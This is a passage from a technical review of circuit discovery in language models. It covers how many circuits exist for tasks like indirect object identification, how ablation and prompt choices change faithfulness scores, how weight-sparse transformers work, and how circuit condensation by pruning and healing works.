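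### Several circuits in a language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found many circuits for the same task in GPT-2, so this does not happen only in toy networks. They trained a mask to find an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. Only 11 edges appeared in all of 20 such circuits, which had an average accuracy of 99.6%. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

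Repeated searches do seem to find a common core, though a very small one. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on one, but 20 random sets of edges as large as these circuits would almost never share even one edge. The circuits shared 11, and the model still got more than 90% of IOI prompts right with only those edges.

Their test was also lenient. It replaced ablated values with zeros and required only that "Mary" score higher than "John". When they ran Edge Pruning with a similar goal, 35 of the 644 edges found across all runs appeared in every circuit. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities instead, 226 of 787 edges did. The stricter test therefore removed much, but not all, of the variation between circuits.

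The smallest circuit they found has three edges and gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit includes none of the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. Because "John" occurs twice, its score would fall more than the score of "Mary". If this explanation is right, the circuit is a shortcut that skips most of the steps the full model uses.

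### Does it matter if there are several?

One response is to add criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges explanations partly by how well they unify different findings, and notes that circuit research has few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Even the existing criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality can conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that simplicity doesn't always identify a single explanation. In one example, a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. The paper argues that recovering a model's one true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

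Another response is to accept that there are many circuits and ask whether they work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a sequence in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, edges shared across most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest running a search several times and keeping the edges most runs select. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

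Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether they can tell the models' internal representations apart. A score of 1 means they can't. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. However, the method doesn't identify the shared explanation, and the IOI test relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

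A more pragmatic response is to judge an explanation by what it lets people do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps someone change it. By this standard, two circuits can both be good explanations. But they may give different predictions on untested inputs, so a single circuit may not show everything the model does.

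Deleting one sufficient circuit may not remove a capability, because other circuits may still produce it. In Chen, Jin and colleagues' experiments, however, deleting either of the two large IOI circuits lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Their search rewarded circuits whose deletion stopped the behaviour, so deleting a circuit found by an ordinary search might be less effective.

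They also deleted the edges of the three-edge circuit from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges deleted | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

It is unclear why the second deletion matters so much, since the edges form a single chain and deleting any one already breaks it. But the result shows why testing parts one at a time can miss an effective cut. One of the three edges carries the input to the first MLP layer, which other tasks also need. A developer could delete only the other two, which stops the behaviour almost as effectively and might do less damage to other tasks, though Chen, Jin and colleagues did not measure this.

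Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar choice among neurons in three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made "Simba" a more likely answer than "Scar".

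Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cut-off between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, and so calls this pattern exploratory.

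A developer can use any of these cuts without knowing how many others exist, and can check directly whether the behaviour stops. But that check covers only the prompts tested, and a different prompt might activate a circuit that the cut missed.

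## Does the circuit change with the prompts and the test?

Circuit searches on the same model can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Some of the differences come from researchers' decisions, such as how to word the prompts, what to put in place of ablated values and how to score the result.

### The choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit retains 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different numbers. The original test ablated whole heads, replaced their outputs with averages and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and the prompts:

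| Change | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first ("John and Mary") instead of second | Higher |

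A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 out of 2.5, or 70%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 150%, which average 100%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gives a lower figure for their circuit.

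Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC recovered the known circuits of two tiny Tracr models with zeros but not with corrupted values. One of these models calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in this model supplies only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so a search that uses corrupted values correctly drops the edge. Zeros erase the position, so a search that uses zeros has to keep it. The known circuit included the edge because it was defined for zeros. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the known circuits to match the type of ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered both perfectly.

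The same issue affects IOI. Replacing activations with averages preserves the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with zeros removes it. A circuit tested with zeros must therefore include the parts that make the model produce a name, as well as those that determine which name. *CircuitKIT* compared twelve circuits, which all scored at least 0.91 when tested by patching. With zeros, the IOI circuit scored 1.00 in the model Phi-2 but only 0.24 in Gemma-2 2B.

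### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score better.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
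- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added, which presumably does nothing.

Circuits built into two Tracr models behaved as expected. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, two came from toy transformers. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python documentation circuit passed only minimality. The other two, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

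The failures on minimality were substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The passes are harder to interpret, because passing the independence test means only that the test detected no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

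The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. Those for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary, though not ideal.

Ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with corrupted values had a larger effect than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when the ablation used zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from deleting a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. A developer trying to remove a capability should therefore check whether the model can still do the task, and not rely on how far one kind of ablation moves a score.

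### Different wording, different circuit

Most searches average their edge scores over a set of prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants kept the task but changed its complexity, its grammar or the kind of things it mentioned. For example, an IOI prompt might name three people instead of two. Another task, entity binding, uses prompts that list which object is in which box and then leave the model to fill in the contents of one box.

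Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1 8B to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges for each variant of a task. They tested each circuit on another variant of the same task and compared its performance with that of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

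| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure can also occur when one mechanism includes another. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

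Comparing edges would not have revealed most of these failures. The median overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways and 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way.

A high score on mixed prompts can also hide separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity binding in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama:

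| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

All but 2% of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the two separate circuits. Someone trying to understand the model could mistake this combination for one general mechanism. A mixed circuit could help with capability removal because it covers several routes to a behaviour, though averaging may still miss a route that only a few prompts use.

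Rai and colleagues address this problem by grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method records which edges matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar edges and finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, the researchers also had to specify the number of groups, which someone studying a new behaviour would not know.

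Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar divisions without using corrupted prompts or ablation values. Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording of the sentence.

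GPT-2 small uses name mover head 9.9 for both groups of prompts, but the head receives different signals in each. If the sentence begins "Jack and Kelly" and Jack is the repeated name, earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. If the answer comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions. A circuit drawn as a list of heads would not show this difference, although deleting head 9.9 would affect both groups.

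Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small also fall into two groups depending on the prompt template, and that the two groups share almost no edges. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

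### Different samples of the same prompts

Circuits can change even between sets of prompts of the same kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this by bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80), although the paraphrases covered only two of the tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under bootstrapping to call a circuit stable.

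Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between the circuits for animacy (whether something is living or non-living) found in three runs with different prompts. *CircuitKIT* found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across random seeds for circuits made of nodes, which are coarser than edges.

Unstable edges are not always a practical problem. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With different samples of prompts, the overlap between edges was only 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. But the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, where 1 is identical. The method averages over many features, so replacing a few edges makes little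 difference, whereas deleting the edges themselves would involve no such averaging.

Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples by changing how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG uses a plain average of the gradients, which treats every step between the corrupted and clean prompts as equally important, even if an edge's value changes mostly in one of them. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change during that step:

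score(e) = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the edge's value at step k and gₖ is the gradient there. Suppose the value goes from 0 to 1.8 in the first step and from 1.8 to 2 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 0. The score for the behaviour changes by 1.8. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 1, while CEAP gets 1 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8.

Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, while EAP-IG sometimes does not. In their tests on four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits from different samples generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. The instability between samples therefore comes partly from the algorithm, and researchers can reduce it.

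### Why one prompt says little

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely between individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They saw this as a serious weakness, because a circuit could match the model on average while failing on many prompts. Wu and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the extreme values. They measure unfaithfulness as

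U = |1 − Q(C)/Q(M)|

where Q is how much the score changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, C is the circuit and M is the full model. If Q(M) is 0.01 and Q(C) is 0.21, then U is 20. If Q(M) is 0.5 and Q(C) is 0.7, the gap is the same, but U is only 0.4. Dividing by a number close to zero makes a small error look enormous.

Their experiments support this explanation. Unfaithfulness was highest on prompts where the full model's score hardly changed, but the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Searching for a separate circuit for each prompt did not remove the extreme values, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause of them.

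A good score on one prompt can be misleading. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding edges raised it to about 80. Researchers should therefore judge a circuit over many prompts and look at the size of the gap as well as the ratio.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even a perfect search would fail if its score rewarded the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests how often this happens on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. The researchers ran four search methods up to 30 times on each task and made all the circuits for a task the same size. They then compared pairs of circuits that the same method had found:

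1. On one set of prompts, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence, using a chosen type of ablation.
2. On new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they measured how often its answer was correct. This test always replaced ablated values with ones from other prompts.
3. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

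The method and size were the same within each pair, so differences in them could not explain a misranking. Each loss in this table is an average over misranked pairs only, measured in percentage points on the new prompts. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that puts its gates on edges.

| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
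| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, therefore applies only to misranked pairs of Edge-SP circuits whose faithfulness the researchers measured using ablation with zeros. It is not the average loss from using faithfulness to choose a circuit. The comparison also favours ablation with values from other prompts, because the test that decides which circuit is better uses the same method. Part of the 11.75 points comes from the disagreement between these two types of ablation, and a circuit that does worse under one is not necessarily a worse account of the model.

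When both tests used values from other prompts, the losses were only one or two points, equivalent to the answers on about one or two of the 100 test prompts. Choosing between similar circuits by faithfulness is unreliable in this setting, but the mistakes are usually small.

Ablating everything around a circuit alters the inputs it receives, and the researchers attribute misranking to these altered inputs. One circuit may perform better with them even though the other does better on the final test. To check this, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the 96 corrections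 show that altered inputs can cause misranking, but not that they cause most of it.

### Algorithm, task or model?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices at once on IOI in GPT-2 small, including the search method, the ablation, the score and the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The behaviour was attributed mainly to early layers in about 48% of the circuits and to late layers in 44%.

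The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits differ so much in size. A third have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000, and circuits of those two sizes can overlap by at most 0.1%. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale found that 27% of pairs disagreed about which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. This is still a lot for an auditor who needs one explanation, but the comparison is too broad to show whether the algorithm, the task or the model is responsible.

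Some of the variation in circuits comes from the discovery algorithms. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they used EAP to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. CEAP's improvement over EAP-IG also shows that better estimates can make circuits more stable. But an algorithm can't remove the variation in the true effects, and it must still select which edges to keep when those effects differ between prompts.

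Poorly defined tasks explain another part of the variation. The missing edge in the Tracr model was an error under one definition of the task and correct under another. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small also divide cleanly by the order of the names, which random errors in the search would not produce. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make explanations more precise but also make "each task has one circuit" true by definition. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability would still have to find every such set of prompts.

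Finding different circuits is stronger evidence that a model has no single circuit for a task when the prompts and the test stay fixed. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeatedly searched for the IOI circuit and found different circuits even under their stricter test. The wording of the prompts can't explain this, but randomness in the search might.

Mahale adds that the circuits in the larger comparison rarely got the same prompts right more often than chance would predict, so they don't seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. By contrast, Makou and colleagues found that structurally different circuits work alike, but they used one search method and varied the words, whereas Mahale also varied the ablation, which can change the task itself. Mahale's smallest circuits also got only about half the prompts right, so many of their errors may be little more than guesses.

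Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because it could also come from too little data. In that case, the differences should shrink as researchers add prompts and measure effects more accurately. Differences that arise because the model has several equally valid circuits will remain even with unlimited data.

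## Can a model be trained to have smaller circuits?

The search methods described so far do not change the model's weights. If a model spreads a behaviour over hundreds of connections, even a perfect search will return a large circuit. The alternative is to train the model so that each behaviour uses fewer connections. Researchers have tried training new models with very few nonzero weights, and training existing models further to concentrate one behaviour in a small part of the network.

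### Weight-sparse transformers

An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning almost all its weights are nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel, or number, in the residual stream. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense model approximates a much larger network with cleanly separated parts, so each of its neurons does several unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

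The models have a design similar to GPT-2's and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model, and the share of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A zeroed weight can return, because each step still computes an update for it and keeps the result if it is large enough.

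Gao and colleagues then searched for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Their graph is much finer than one made of attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. Like Edge Pruning, the search trains a mask, but it masks nodes instead of edges and uses the task loss instead of the KL divergence. It replaces each removed node's activation with its average over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

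At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, i.e. one that predicts code equally well in general. Deleting only these circuits from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the tasks, so the model depended on them. Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved predictions, since each neuron then has fewer connections and the connections can go in more places.

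### Closing a string

The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model chooses the right mark as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. A second neuron classifies them and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
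2. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark. It copies the classifier's value from there.
3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

This account describes individual weights, whereas the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists of whole heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by reading the weights, without prompts designed for the task.

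### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. To do this, it estimates how deeply the list is nested:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket sets three residual channels that mark it as a bracket.
2. An attention head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it computes the average of this bracket signal. It writes the average to another channel as a measure of depth.
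3. A second head compares the measure with a threshold and makes "]]" more likely only if the measure is above it.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the model chooses "]]" when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly chooses "]]". If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly chooses "]". Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and cause the opposite mistake.

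Both kinds of prompt produced the predicted mistakes. For long lists, Gao and colleagues confirmed the failure in the full, unablated model and found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence of understanding than a good faithfulness score, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it.

But the explanation took a lot of manual work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted. For this one, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the attention channels and neurons that the researchers left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts designed for the task.

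### Costs and bridges

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are built to multiply large solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little work. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

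Researchers have tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to correspond to the dense one layer by layer, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates activations between the two models in both directions. During training, they ran hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to make each hybrid's output match the dense model's.

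A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The experiments show that the bridges can carry a concept into the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model computes it in the same way.

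### Do pruned circuits match the sparse model?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then used the same kind of pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow "when Leo went to the woods," with "is" and follow the same sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour that the full model doesn't have, although here it needed more nodes.

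Circuits for real tasks could also be misleading. In prompts such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits used the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

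Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori's experiments also replaced ablated values with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new inputs, the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, so some of the circuits included in the 16-fold average over 20 tasks could still take shortcuts.

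### Explaining one weight at a time

Another approach studies each weight in the full model, without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote short Python rules describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

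To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule could not apply to more than half of all positions. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
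|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The exact percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with all four rule-writing models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

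The rules can show details that are not visible in a neuron's overall activity. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for some of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning.

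### Condensing a circuit in an existing model

Extra training can shrink circuits without starting from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models to use fewer attention connections without increasing their pretraining loss. The resulting circuits were orders of magnitude smaller. *Circuit Condensation* describes a more targeted method, which concentrates one chosen behaviour. It looks for a set of edges z and weight changes θ that solve

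minimise |z| subject to acc(z, θ) ≥ acc(full) − 0.05 and ρ(θ) ≤ 1.05

Here |z| is the number of edges, acc is accuracy on the task, and ρ is the trained model's perplexity on other text divided by the original's. The method starts with every edge and repeats four steps:

1. **Rank:** score the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. **Prune:** ablate the lowest-scoring 30%, using values from corrupted prompts.
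3. **Heal:** train an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the remaining circuit gives the same probabilities as the original model.
4. **Accept or restore:** keep the cut if it meets both conditions. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted version and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

The model's original weights stay fixed, and the adapter adds only 1% to 2% more weights. The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's output rather than the right answer, because an adapter trained on the right answer could relearn the task through the remaining edges.

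The experiments covered 32 settings, pairing four tasks with eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of them, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at comparable accuracy. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller at most. The condensed circuit was larger in the other two settings, with 453 edges instead of 240 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and 1,877 instead of 798 for Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B.

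A control ran the same loop without changing any weights. Its circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 settings, by an average factor of 7.4, so most of the reduction comes from training rather than from a better search. The last two columns of this table show the trained model's accuracy after either the condensed circuit or the same number of random edges is deleted.

| Task | Times smaller than EAP-IG's circuit | Times smaller than without weight changes | Accuracy without the circuit | Accuracy without random edges |
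|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 22.7 | 52% | 98% |
| Induction | 18.2 | 12.4 | 0% | 96% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 | 4.5 | 22% | 62% |
| Python documentation | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0% | 97% |

The full loop of pruning and healing also matters. Healing without pruning left the behaviour as spread out as before, and ordinary fine-tuning on the task only halved the size of the circuits. Training the mask and the adapter together, without the loop, produced an acceptable circuit in only 12 settings, but five of those circuits were smaller than the condensed ones. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit from this simpler method had 5 edges, compared with 58 from condensation, so condensation doesn't always produce the smallest circuit that training can reach.

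### Small enough to test every subset

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, and therefore at most 8,192 subsets each, which made it possible to test every subset. The smallest comparable circuit from an unmodified model had 68 edges and about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

In 11 of the 19 circuits, no smaller subset of the edges was faithful. *Circuit Condensation* calls these circuits "exactly minimal". They are subset-minimal in Hadad and colleagues' terms, because the test doesn't rule out a smaller faithful circuit made of other edges. Seven of the remaining eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

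Testing pairs of edges was also feasible for many of the larger circuits. In all 48 circuits tested this way, some pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects. An edge interacted in this way with a median of 7.4 others. Understanding a small circuit therefore still requires working out how its edges depend on each other.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit can be compared with the one that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand:

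| | Condensed | Unmodified model, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads in the manual circuit (of 26) | 17 | 25 |
| Heads with no known role | 7 | 36 |

The condensed circuit is easier to read because a much larger share of its heads have known roles. But it omits nine of the manual circuit's heads, including three of the eight backup name movers, so the larger circuit is a better guide for removing the behaviour from the original model.

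### Does the trained circuit describe the original model?

The main objection to condensation is that it changes the model it is supposed to explain. Healing makes the circuit's outputs match the original model's, but the adapter could produce those outputs in a different way than the original did. *Circuit Condensation* reports several checks for this.

The condensed circuit's outputs match the original model's fairly well. In the median run, the two gave the same answer on 96.5% of test prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit's KL divergence from the original was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the circuit from the unmodified model. However, healing trains the circuit to reduce this divergence, so the match is weak evidence that the internal steps are the same.

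Condensation also kept edges that were already important. In the median setting, the circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size. Some overlap is expected because condensation starts from the original weights and uses EAP-IG to choose which edges to cut. According to the paper, the same edges could also carry different information after training.

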